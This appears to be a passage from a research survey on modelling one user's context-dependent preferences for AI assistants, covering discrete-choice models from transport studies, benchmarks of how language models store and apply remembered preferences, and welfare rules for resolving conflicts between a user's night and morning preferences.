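The disagreement is easier to see with three replies of length 0 (short), 0.5 (medium) and 1 (long). Suppose the user's ideal length is 0 for work and 1 for studying, and a reply's utility is −4 times the squared difference between its length and the ideal. This is twice the penalty in the earlier example of revising at the office.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
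|---|---|---|---|
| Work profile | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Study profile | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| Equal mixture of the two | 37% | 27% | 37% |
| One blended profile with an ideal length of 0.5 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

For someone revising at the office, a medium reply is the assistant's worst guess if the mixture is correct, but by far its best if the blended profile is correct.

Comparisons between a short and a long reply cannot distinguish the two models, because both predict 50%. Comparisons between a medium and a short reply can, since the mixture predicts that 61% of choices will favour the medium reply and the blended profile predicts 73%. By the standard formula, a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power needs about 120 of these comparisons. If the choice is among all three lengths, about 17 choices are enough.

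The same three replies should also appear in ordinary study and work sessions. Under the mixture, the medium reply's share stays at 27% in every setting, but under continuous weights it rises to 58% in the in-between setting. If people chose medium replies simply as a compromise, that share should be high everywhere.

Several choices per session would also help distinguish separate profiles from a blended one. Suppose one profile stays active throughout each session at the office, but the active profile varies between sessions. Two choices from the same session would then match 59% of the time, and two from different sessions 34% of the time. With the blended profile, both figures would be 42%.

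Length is a convenient feature for such an experiment, but it can distort some training methods. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that variation in reply length can affect the estimated scale of preferences in DPO, even when their strength is unchanged. Researchers would therefore need to check that the training method did not cause an apparent change in someone's preferences.

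### Early comparisons in transport

Transport researchers have compared latent class models with mixed logits for more than twenty years. In nearly all of this work, each person has one fixed set of weights, so the question is whether *people* fall into a few types or vary continuously. The results are useful evidence about the two kinds of model, but they don't show how one person's preferences change between contexts.

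In Greene and Hensher's study of New Zealand drivers, the model with three latent classes fitted better than the mixed logit (log-likelihoods of −3,533 and −3,595), but it had 23 parameters and the mixed logit had seven. In the mixed logit, only the weights on travel time varied between drivers, and the researchers fixed the spread of those weights relative to their average. The mixed logit has a slightly better BIC if the sample size is the number of choices, but the latent class model has a better one if it is the number of drivers.

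The two models also made different predictions. One model's probabilities for individual choices explained 78% of the variation in the other's for the four-lane road without a median strip, but only 36% for the two-lane road. If journeys on the two-lane road took 50% longer, the mixed logit predicted that the road's share of choices would fall by 9.3 percentage points, while the latent class model predicted a fall of 3.0. Greene and Hensher called the comparison inconclusive. They judged both models on the choices used to fit them, so the study cannot show which forecast was better.

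*A Comparison between Latent Class Model and Mixed Logit Model* (Shen, Sakata and Hashimoto, 2006) found a much clearer advantage for latent classes. It surveyed 467 people in one part of Osaka and 453 in another, and each person chose between monorail, car and bus eight times. The log-likelihood of a model with three classes was 366 points higher than that of the mixed logit in the first survey and 676 points higher in the second. The three-class model also scored higher on an index of how much a model improves on predictions from overall market shares, with 0.326 against 0.144 in the first survey and 0.222 against 0.062 in the second.

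Again, the mixed logit was at a disadvantage, because it let only the weights on time and frequency vary, while the latent class model let every weight vary, including a constant for each mode of transport. In the first survey, the largest class, with 59% of people, had a constant for cars of −18.6, so its members practically never chose to drive. The mixed logit gave everyone the same constant for cars, so it could not describe these people well. Some of the advantage of latent classes may therefore come from letting the right weights vary, and not from sorting people into types. Shen, Sakata and Hashimoto also tested the models on the same choices they had used to fit them, and they cautioned against concluding that latent classes are always superior.

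### A model with 2,048 classes

Enough latent classes can also approximate a continuous distribution. Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, arranged the classes in a grid, with two possible values for each of three constants and four for each of four weights on travel time. This makes 2³ × 4⁴ = 2,048 combinations. Because classes on the grid share these values, the model has to estimate only 22 values, plus the proportion of people in each class. As the grid becomes finer, it can approximate a distribution of any shape.

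One test used simulated car buyers whose weights clustered around three separate peaks. A grid of 3,125 classes recovered the peaks, while a continuous model that assumed normal and lognormal distributions missed them. The grid's typical error in estimating how the weights varied together was 0.09, compared with 0.85 for the continuous model. Even so, the continuous model recovered the average weights reasonably well, as did the grid.

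The real data came from a travel survey in the San Francisco Bay Area. Vij and Krueger fitted the models to 30,166 journeys to work or education and tested them on 3,440 journeys by other people.

| Model | Parameters | BIC | Log-likelihood on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit with personal characteristics | 28 | 20,507 | −1,066 |
| Mixed logit, normal weights | 36 | 15,306 | −803 |
| Mixed logit, lognormal weights | 36 | 15,519 | −824 |
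| 2,048 classes, unequal spacing | 2,090 | 35,031 | −780 |

The grid predicted new people's choices best, despite having by far the worst BIC. The BIC penalises each of the grid's 2,090 parameters, many of which may be shares close to zero, so it is a poor guide to how well such a model predicts. The grid's advantage over the normal mixed logit is small, at about 0.007 per journey, and may come from correlations between weights, which the mixed logits did not allow.

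This result doesn't support the view that people have a few distinct profiles, because nobody could recognise themselves in one of 2,048 classes. A smaller grid in the same study suggests how a short list can mislead. When each weight on travel time could take only two values, people seemed either almost indifferent to time or extremely sensitive to it. With four values, a larger share were moderately sensitive. A developer who allowed only two values for the weight on length might similarly find "long" and "short" users in a population where most people are in between.

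### Why a better fit may not give better forecasts

The most thorough comparison began with Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*. They fitted seven models to each of two datasets and tested three kinds of prediction: for the choices used in fitting, for new people, and for later choices by the same people. In November 2026 they released a much longer version, *Model fit vs prediction performance*, which repeats the tests on five splits of the data and adds a more flexible mixture. The results here come from that version. (By BIC, the travel data gave the same ranking in 2025: 5,411 for the mixed logit, 6,438 for latent classes and 7,705 for the plain logit. The 2025 table of sample sizes had the two datasets' columns swapped, which the new version corrects.)

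In one dataset, a smartphone app recorded 11,022 trips that 373 people made by car, bus, rail, taxi or bicycle, or on foot. The other is a survey from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 2,147 people in the UK each made six choices. Each time, they could pick one of two vaccines, either free or for a fee, or no vaccination.

The table compares four models on the travel data. The flexible mixture spreads its probability over 5,000 points. Except for the BIC, each figure is the mean probability that a model assigned to the mode of transport the person used.

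| Model | BIC | New people, no history | New people, fourth trip after three observed | Known people, no history | Known people, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 6,598 | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Three latent classes | 5,497 | 0.766 | 0.791 | 0.762 | 0.825 |
| Flexible mixture | 4,984 | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.855 |
| Mixed logit | 4,698 | 0.739 | 0.815 | 0.735 | 0.857 |

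Without a person's history, the ranking is exactly the reverse of the ranking by BIC. With the history, the two rankings agree.

The explanation lies in what the likelihood of repeated choices measures. For any mixture, the logarithm of the likelihood of one person's choices is

ln L_n = Σ_t ln P(y_nt | y_n1, …, y_n,t−1)

Each term is the score of a forecast that already uses the person's earlier choices. A mixture therefore has an advantage over a plain logit from the second choice onwards, as it did within a session in the running example, but this doesn't help predict a new person's first choice.

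Hess and van Cranenburgh call this part of the fit "choice consistency". In all 14 comparisons, seven for each dataset, it accounted for more than 90% of the improvement over models without mixing. On the travel data, the mixed logit's log-likelihood was 986 points higher than the plain logit's. Choice consistency contributed 1,114 points, so the mixed logit was 128 points worse than the plain logit at predicting the same trips one at a time.

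The likely reason is that people repeated their choices more than the model's assumptions about taste could explain, though Hess and van Cranenburgh leave the source of the extra repetition open. It may come from return trips, since someone who drives to work usually has to drive the car home, from a wrong assumption about how tastes are distributed, or from errors in the data on travel times and costs. The mixed logit can match the extra repetition only with larger differences between people's tastes. Its estimated standard deviation for the general attractiveness of buses was 2.7, but fell to 0.02 when the researchers fitted it to single trips. When refitted this way, latent classes and the mixed logit both predicted new people's choices slightly better than the plain logit, with mean probabilities of 0.787 and 0.781 respectively.

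The mean probability somewhat exaggerates the plain logit's advantage, because this measure rewards overconfidence. If someone chooses the bus 70% of the time, a model that correctly predicts 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one that always predicts the bus with certainty scores 0.70. Log loss does not have this flaw, and by that measure the plain logit's lead over the mixed logit for new people was small (0.440 against 0.450).

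### Why assistants are the exception

Transport planners mostly forecast for people whose past choices they have never seen, so a model that needs a history may be of little use to them. An assistant, however, talks to the same person repeatedly and observes another choice each time the user picks a reply or asks for a shorter one. The 2025 paper treated forecasts from a person's own choices as a rare exception, available only for people whose data had helped to fit the model. The new version shows that such forecasts also work for new people, without refitting.

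Even a short history improved predictions. For new people, the mean probability from the mixed logit rose by 6.2 percentage points after one observed trip and by 8.9 after three. A full history, typically 23 trips, added about 12 points for known people. On the vaccine data, five earlier choices raised the mean probability for the sixth from 0.33 to 0.41 with latent classes and to 0.46 with the mixed logit. The mixed logit also had the lower log loss, 1.08 versus 1.17.

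A small number of classes limits how much a model can learn about one person. Suppose a model has only two classes, with weights of −2 and +2 on length, and a user's true weight is 1. This user picks the long reply 73% of the time. After about 50 choices, the model will very probably assign the second class a probability close to 1, and so predict that the user picks the long reply 88% of the time. More choices will not correct the error, because neither class fits. A continuous model can keep moving its estimate towards 1.

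The number of possible weights seems to matter more than whether their distribution is continuous. The flexible mixture is discrete, but it has 5,000 points and came within 0.002 of the mixed logit for known people on the travel data. On the vaccine data it matched the mixed logit's mean probability, but its log loss was no better than the latent classes'. The researchers chose three classes based on the BIC, so a model with more classes might have closed some of the gap.

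All these models assume that a person's tastes are stable, so for the user with an exam and an office job, a history that mixed the two settings would again suggest a weight near 0. The mixed logit's advantage in these tests is therefore good evidence for describing *each person* with continuous weights, but it doesn't show whether one person's study and work preferences are two separate points or the ends of a continuous scale.

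### Evidence from language models

Few studies of language models compare the two approaches fairly. MiCRo did better than ArmoRM on one set of test comparisons and worse on another, but the two models were trained on different data. Much of the other work improves one approach without testing it against the other.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes the usual continuous model, which has the same form as reward factorization. In this form, all users share the same features, and each user has one fixed list of weights.

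Other researchers group users instead. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) presents a method that alternates between sorting users into clusters and updating each cluster's reward model. Its clusters were more compact and better separated than those from methods that learn about each user individually before forming clusters, but this does not guarantee accurate predictions. The paper argues that sharing data within a cluster helps when each person has given little feedback, which is the main practical argument for profiles.

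*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) trains language models to predict which film a person will watch next. Using more clusters of people improved the predictions, and assigning people to ten clusters at random made them worse. This shows that the clusters contained useful information. The improvement from more clusters also fits the transport studies, where using too few classes lost detail.

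A much smaller study, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), divided 21 raters into two groups. A single reward model for all raters picked the preferred reply 52.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for separate models of the two groups. All three figures are close to chance, so the comparison provides very little evidence about the value of profiles.

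None of these language-model studies tests one person across contexts. Researchers could do so by collecting choices from the same users while they study, work and revise at the office, then training both kinds of model on the same sessions. One model would have a few profiles whose probabilities depend on the context, and the other would have weights that vary continuously with the context. The fairest measure would be log loss on later sessions, calculated before the user's first choice in each session and again after each choice.

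The comparison should include a hybrid. Vij and Krueger review models in which each class has its own bell curve of weights instead of a single value. For one user, such a model could have a study profile and a work profile, with some variation around each. If the user does want medium-length replies when revising at the office, the data could support a third profile between them.

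## Can assistants tell which preference applies?

Separate study and work profiles are useful only if the assistant can identify which one applies to a request. Continuous weights also depend on identifying the context, and an assistant that asks clarifying questions has to recognise when it can't do so. Only an approach that uses a single profile for every context avoids this requirement.

Suppose a user at the office complains that a reply is too long, and months later makes another request there. To respond well, the assistant has to store what the user wanted and where, find that record, judge whether it applies to the new request, and write accordingly. Researchers have tested language models on each of these steps, mostly with invented users.

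### Inferring a preference from earlier conversations

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 756 simulated conversation histories. One invented user is a researcher who sticks to classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, because of past disagreements, but readily uses computational methods with Dr. Park.

Each history contains eight earlier sessions and a new request. Every session opens with a request that names one "context factor", such as a person, a place or a tool. A language model playing the user then comments on the assistant's replies, hinting at the preference without stating it, until a reply satisfies it completely. The new request involves a factor from an earlier session, and the tested model has to infer what the user will want this time. There are 252 histories of each type:

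- **Consistent:** at least one earlier session has the same factor and the same preference as the new request.
- **Contrastive:** another session also has a different factor and the opposite preference.
- **Changing:** the user also used to hold the opposite preference about the same factor.

To score an answer, GPT-4o splits both the true preference and the inferred one into short checklist items. An item scores 1 if the other preference fully covers it, 0.5 if partly, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the average score of the inferred items, and recall is the average score of the true ones. Suppose the researcher wants classical methods, cautious claims and short proofs, and a model infers classical methods, cautious claims, a formal tone and plenty of diagrams. Two of the model's four items are right, so precision is 50%. It found two of the three true items, so recall is 67%.

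The best model did slightly worse than this. The table shows six of the ten and includes F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with relevant sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0 | 59.5 | 49.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40.1 | 63.5 | 49.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 65.8 |
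| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.2 | 45.1 | 36.2 | 66.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 30.7 | 28.6 | 52.5 |

Across all the histories, no model exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't cover the assistants of late 2026.

The last column gives results for an "oracle" condition, in which the model sees only the sessions that share the preference behind the new request. This raised F1 by 18 to 30 points. The gain shows how much models lose by failing to pick out the right sessions, although the shorter input may also have helped. The remaining gap to 100 is mostly due to the difficulty of working out a preference from hints.

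Following a preference was much easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies averaged 7.2 out of 10 for satisfying the user's preference when it had the full history, 8.6 when it had only the relevant sessions, and 9.6 when the researchers told it the preference.

Kim and colleagues also read 50 poor answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had taken a preference from the wrong context in 86% of its poor answers. Llama 3.1 405B had done so in 40%, and in another 50% it had guessed from the new request or from common sense.

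Changing histories were the easiest for the models, though the researchers had expected them to be the hardest. The average F1 over the ten models was 47 for changing histories, 42 for consistent ones and 40 for contrastive ones. Models seem to rely on the most recent sessions, which tend to be the relevant ones in a changing history. This works for a novice who has become an expert, but someone who wants long replies when revising and short ones at work would get long replies at the office after an evening of revision.

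In another condition, the models first summarised each session and then worked from their summaries. Mistral 7B gained 13 points, while the strongest models gained little or did slightly worse. Most of the improvement was in recall, so the summaries helped weaker models extract preferences but not choose between contexts.

Real use is likely to be harder than this test. CUPID allows only one context factor per session, so it doesn't cover situations that combine two, such as revising for an exam at the office. Its histories average about 8,200 tokens, and *Towards Realistic Personalization* (2026) found that performance drops significantly as histories get longer and users express their preferences less explicitly.

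### Setting a known preference aside

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave models the user's preference directly and tested only whether they could judge when to use it. One invented user thinks food is not worth ordering unless it is mouth-numbingly hot. At a noodle place, this user asks, "What should I order?" In one situation, only the user is eating from the bowl. In the other, the user is sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user still has this preference in the second situation, but it should no longer decide what to order.

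The test contains 1,227 such pairs, covering 45 preferences. In each pair, the preference and the request stay the same and only the situation changes. In one version of the task, the model chooses from four replies: one follows the preference, one departs from it and acknowledges this, one departs from it silently, and one is off topic. In the other version, the model writes its own reply, and a second model judges whether the reply relied on the preference and whether it suits the situation. The table gives percentages of pairs for eight models from 2026.

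| Model | Chose suitable replies to both situations | Wrote suitable replies to both | Used the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 13.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
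| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

In 89% to 98% of pairs, depending on the model, models writing their own replies either succeeded in both situations or used the preference in both. Other failures, such as ignoring a preference they should have used, were rare.

#### Why models choose better than they write

Some of the gap comes from the scoring, and Lu and colleagues warn against comparing the two success rates directly. A written reply counts as using the preference even if it does so only implicitly. The researchers also left out 6% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model, because an output was invalid or a reply covered both possibilities ("X if you're alone, Y if you have company"). This exclusion cannot explain the low scores, because all eight models would still have succeeded in less than 30% of pairs if every excluded pair had been a success.

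The four options also make choosing easier. When the researchers removed the stored memories, five models no longer knew the preference but still chose the reply that matched it in 30% to 40% of the situations it suited, and in only 2% to 3% of the others. The gap was 28 to 37 points without the memories and 54 to 58 points with them. Some of the models' apparent skill at judging when a preference applies is therefore skill at picking a reply that fits the situation.

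But the models also failed to act on distinctions they could make. In 72% to 92% of the pairs where a model had chosen suitable replies to both situations, it still used the preference in both when writing its own replies.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a stored preference as a requirement and then look for a way to satisfy it. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Given four options, Claude Opus 5 chose ordinary drip coffee. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later from another shop. A list of options shows the model that it can set the preference aside, whereas in free writing it has to generate that option itself. This explanation is plausible but untested. The example also shows that the labels can be debatable, since a real coffee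 enthusiast might prefer to wait.

Cutting the number of stored memories from 16 to 5 did not consistently help models decide when a preference applies. It worked better to give them an instruction that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies now. The instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate in writing from 17.9% to 26.8% and reduced how often it used the preference in both situations from 71% to 54%.

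In a further experiment, the researchers gave a model the preference, the request and the situation, and asked it separately whether the preference was relevant and whether it should apply. The model called the preference relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs, which is reasonable, because a taste for hot food is relevant to any dinner. But it was 62.7 points more likely to say that the preference should apply when the situation suited it than when it didn't. That is close to the 64.9 points the best model achieved when choosing among replies, although here the model saw no replies. This suggests a more promising approach, in which an assistant could decide which preferences apply before it starts writing and leave out the rest.

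### Messages that other people will read

Assistants increasingly write on a user's behalf, and the reader may not share the user's tastes. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) created ten users with about 152 stored facts each, five of which were style preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. Models wrote formal messages for these users in 39 situations, including a loan application to a bank and a tax query to the US Internal Revenue Service.

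Three of the researchers independently judged which preferences belonged in each message, and the test includes only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences were suitable. For example, bold formatting might be fine in a letter to a tax official, but jokes would not be. The table shows the percentages of suitable and unsuitable preferences that the four largest models applied. For the last column, the models were also instructed to leave out preferences that did not suit the task.

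| Model | Suitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7 | 86.5 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 61.2 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9 | 53.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 | 41.0 | 21.5 |

In one loan application, a model greeted the bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard". All ten tested models could list every stored preference, so poor recall did not cause such mistakes. These mistakes also made some messages less useful. Gemini 3 Pro's average score for completing the task was 4.9 out of 5 without stored preferences and 3.7 with them.

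Yoon and colleagues conclude that models apply all preferences more often or less often together, instead of selecting among them. This fits the results for Mistral 7B, the smallest model, which applied only 50% of the suitable preferences and 38% of the unsuitable ones. It fits the four largest models less well, because they applied almost the same share of suitable preferences as one another but between 41% and 86% of the unsuitable ones.

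The extra instruction reduced the use of suitable preferences by less than four percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro could evidently tell that jokes don't belong in a loan application, but it seldom acted on this without the extra instruction. Reasoning before answering also helped only when that instruction was present. With ordinary instructions, reasoning made models apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. With the extra instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 applied more suitable preferences and fewer unsuitable ones than the version without reasoning.

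A similar instruction helped much less when models wrote their own replies in PairPref. This may be because formal letters follow familiar conventions, and leaving out an emoji is easier than finding a different dinner. Both tests measure common sense about situations, since most people would agree on the right answers. An assistant also has to learn individual preferences, such as a particular user wanting long replies when studying.

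### Learning from a user's reactions

Li and colleagues tested that kind of learning in an environment called MemPABench, with four simulated users based on television characters. The assistant works for each user through 99 sessions covering four months. Users react to what the assistant does, for example by objecting to a reminder they did not ask for, but they do not name their preferred setting. Each user also goes through five scripted events, each of which changes one preference in one context.

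When a task calls for a choice, the assistant has to explicitly select a setting, such as "terse" or "detailed". This lets the researchers distinguish a wrong choice from a right one that the assistant carries out badly.

They combined four language models with four memory systems. File memory keeps written notes, which the assistant reads in full. Simple RAG, Mem0 and MemOS search their stored material for entries similar to the user's latest message. The table gives percentages averaged over the four models. The second column covers the 18 preferences that differ between work and personal life, and counts a case as correct only if the assistant was right in both. The third covers the 20 preferences that changed, and counts a case as correct only if the assistant was right both before and after the change.

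| Memory | All settings correct | Right in both contexts | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Simple RAG | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| File memory | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Told the correct setting | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Random selection would get 45.2% of the settings right, so the three systems that search their memory added almost nothing. Li and colleagues looked at what these systems had shown the assistant before it chose, and found an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for file memory.

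In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder at work. All four systems had stored the objection, but only file memory showed it to the assistant. Simple RAG retrieved the old reminder but not the user's reaction to it. This is probably because a message about a meeting resembles earlier messages about meetings more than it resembles a complaint about the assistant's behaviour.

File memory helped the assistant follow changes but not keep contexts apart. In 26.9% of the cases in the second column, the assistant applied one context's setting in the other. For example, one user asked the assistant in a personal session to handle one task at a time. File memory recorded this as a general rule, without its context, and the assistant then applied it at work, where the user wanted several topics organised together. Only 18 preferences differ between contexts, so the apparent drop from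 21.8% to 14.4% is uncertain.

When the researchers told the assistant the correct setting, it chose correctly almost every time. The assistant therefore didn't have to store the preference, find it or match it to the context, so the result doesn't show how much each step contributes to the errors.

Even when assistants chose the correct setting, they did not always follow it well. For five settings, including terse replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of the replies after a correct choice followed the setting well, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section giving three reasons for the date it had picked. "Terse" is among the hardest settings to carry out, which is a problem for the user who wants two lines at the office.

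*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a memory that keeps the context by storing each preference as a condition and an action, such as "at work" and "reply in two lines". A small language model extracts these pairs from the last few turns. Its training included conversations that express no preference, so that it would learn when to record nothing. This format would suit the user who asked for one task at a time. But if nothing in those turns shows that the conversation is personal, the system has to get the condition from somewhere else, such as the time, the app or the user.

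### People judging replies based on their own memories

In all these tests, the researchers or a language model decided in advance what the user wanted, but in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* the users decided for themselves. The 87 participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to create a profile of themselves and a list of recent questions, and added recent events from their lives. They then compared pairs of replies to those questions, both written by the same model, one with nine stored memories and one with none. The table shows which reply people preferred under each set of instructions the model received.

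| Instruction about memories | With memories | Without memories | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memories made replies worse about as often as they made them better, and replies were judged less favourably when the model was encouraged to use memories more. This supports the finding from tests with invented users that assistants rely too much on what they have stored.

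The problem may differ in size, though. Claude Opus 5 used the stored preference in both situations in 89% of PairPref's pairs. But with the middle instruction in this study, people preferred its replies with memories to those without by 48% to 37%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the replies without memories by 60% to 31%. In PairPref, the preference is unsuitable in half of the situations by design, and nobody knows how often that happens in everyday use. This study can't show how large the problem is, because for each participant the researchers selected the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memories had made the biggest difference.

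People also disagreed with automatic judges. Among the pairs with a clear preference, people chose the reply with memories 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for a pretrained reward model. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 58% of people's choices and the reward model 53%. Always picking the reply without memories would have been right 55% of the time. A developer who used such judges to train an assistant could teach it to overuse memories. The judges in tests like BenchPreS have an easier task, because they only check whether a reply reflects a particular preference. BenchPreS's judge agreed with people on 89% of 300 replies.

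The study provides little evidence about variation within one person. It did not record the situations in which participants had asked their questions, so it is unclear whether a memory that made a reply worse was out of context, out of date or irrelevant. Tests with invented users can show what assistants miss when preferences depend on context, but not how often real preferences do, because the designers decided how much each user's preferences would vary.

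### Better routing, better memory or a question

An assistant needs a better memory when it never receives the relevant preference, as with the three search systems in MemPABench, or receives it without its context, as with file memory. A search system could look for the user's earlier reactions to the assistant's behaviour as well as for similar topics. File memory should store the context with the preference.

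Better routing would help when the assistant has all the information but uses the wrong part of it. DeepSeek-R1 did this in CUPID when it applied preferences from the wrong sessions, and so did the models that put jokes into loan applications. A router that picks a profile for each request could address both problems, but it would have to judge whether a preference applies, not only whether it is related to the request's topic.

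Neither remedy is enough if the assistant recognises the situation but still writes the wrong reply. Suppose an assistant has stored a preference for long replies, but the user is now at work and wants short ones. The assistant recognises this 90% of the time, but writes a short reply in only a fifth of those cases and a long one otherwise. With the weights from the running example, the user gets the reply they prefer 26% of the time. Asking a question that removed all doubt about the situation would raise this only to 27%, whereas it would rise to 80.5% if the assistant always acted on what it already recognises. In such cases, developers need to train the model to act on the situation it recognises, or have it check its draft against the profile it has chosen.

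A question is most useful when neither the request nor the available cues reveal the situation. CUPID, PairPref and BenchPreS don't test this, because their requests or descriptions state the relevant circumstances, and a question would often only make the user repeat them. A question would be more useful for the user who asks about thermodynamics in the same words at home and at the office, for someone in a situation with no precedent, or for the coffee drinker, who alone knows whether drip coffee now is better than good coffee later. In these cases, the assistant can weigh the value of asking against the trouble it causes.

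Yoon and colleagues point out that checking with the user does not suit agents that are supposed to send messages unattended. Even when a user is there to answer, assistants may not ask, as Yang and colleagues found with contradictory memories.

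## Which profile should the system serve when they conflict?

Even if an assistant could always identify the active profile, it would still have to decide whether to serve it. This is easy for the user with an exam and an office job, because the two profiles cover different occasions. While studying, this user does not object to getting short replies at work. Profiles conflict when they contain different preferences for the same occasion.

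Suppose a user scrolls through videos late at night and says in the morning that they want to stop. Even if a model predicted both the scrolling and the complaint perfectly, its developers wouldn't know what the system should do at midnight. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) builds a dataset around such conflicts, including those between immediate and delayed gratification, but developers still have to decide which preference the system should serve.

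### Four rules for one decision

Suppose the system has three options at midnight. The table scores each one by the user's night profile and by their morning profile.

| Option | Night profile | Morning profile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep playing videos | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Stop after ten more minutes | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Stop now | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system serves the profile that is active now, the videos keep playing. This respects what the user wants at the time, but the morning complaint never counts, because the morning profile is never active at midnight.

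Averaging the profiles gives the user ten more minutes, but this result depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the night scores would make the average favour playing on, and tripling the morning scores would make it favour stopping now. The user's choices can't determine the right scale, because large weights in a logit model may only reflect consistent choices, and someone who scrolls very consistently doesn't necessarily gain more from scrolling.

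Following the profile that the user endorses on reflection means stopping now. But people's reflections can be wrong. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted help, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. They ranked the effort a task required slightly lower, though its correlation was about 0.6. This shows that people can misjudge why they choose something, which is different from being wrong about what they would like to choose.

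The most cautious rule is to act only where all profiles agree. Here the two profiles rank the options in opposite orders, so the rule never recommends a change, and whoever sets the default decides the outcome. If the videos play automatically, they keep playing, and if the app is closed, it stays closed.

### Ranking only what the user never contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which appeared as a journal article in 2009, developed a careful version of the agreement rule for measuring welfare. They rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when both are available:

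x P* y if y is not in C(X, d), for every menu X containing x and y and every condition d

C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from menu X under condition d. The condition is something that may affect the choice but should not affect how an outsider evaluates the options, such as the default or the time of the decision. For the scroller, d is midnight or morning.

This ranking never contains a cycle, however erratic the choices are. It also never places an option the person chose from a menu below another option on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this second property ranks fewer pairs. If every menu can occur under every condition, and the person maximises one utility function in each condition, the ranking places one option above another exactly when every profile does.

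The drawback is that it leaves many pairs of options unranked. The table gives averages for a system with ten options, where each profile ranks the options independently of the other profiles.

| Number of profiles | Pairs ranked, out of 45 | Options that no other option beats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 6.9 |

With two exactly opposite profiles, the rule ranks no pairs of options, so all ten remain. One person's profiles would usually agree more than this, since a person wants videos to load in any context.

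A single random slip is also enough to remove the ranking. A user who picks the long reply 88.1% of the time has a 92% chance of picking the short one at least once in 20 comparisons. A system would therefore have to apply the rule to estimated profiles rather than to the raw record.

Delayed rewards make the ranking even less complete. In a common model of impatience, a person counts today's rewards in full and multiplies all later ones by a fraction β. Suppose β is 0.95, each period is a day, and there is no other discounting. Bernheim and Rangel's formula then ranks a reward 30 days away above one today only if it is at least 4.7 times as large, and below it only if it is less than 1.05 times as large. The unranked range is so wide because the person may choose today's reward if they expect to give in to some other temptation during the month.

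#### Setting aside unreliable choices

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to make the ranking more complete by excluding choices made in unreliable conditions. They want evidence that the person misunderstood the options, for example through inattention, poor memory or a wrong forecast. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These pedestrians miss traffic coming from the right, so their choice to step out doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car.

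The late-night choice may be unreliable in the same way. If the user expects to watch for five minutes and then watches for an hour, they misunderstood what they were choosing. Excluding that choice leaves only the morning ranking, which puts stopping now first. But if the user knows exactly how long they will watch and how tired they will be, this argument gives no reason to ignore what they want at midnight.

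Asking the user in the morning which profile should count does not resolve the conflict because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, the answer is another choice made at a distance from the temptation. Some people trust such choices because they avoid lapses of self-control, while others think that people can appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. A developer who favours the morning profile therefore needs evidence about the conditions in which the user made each choice.

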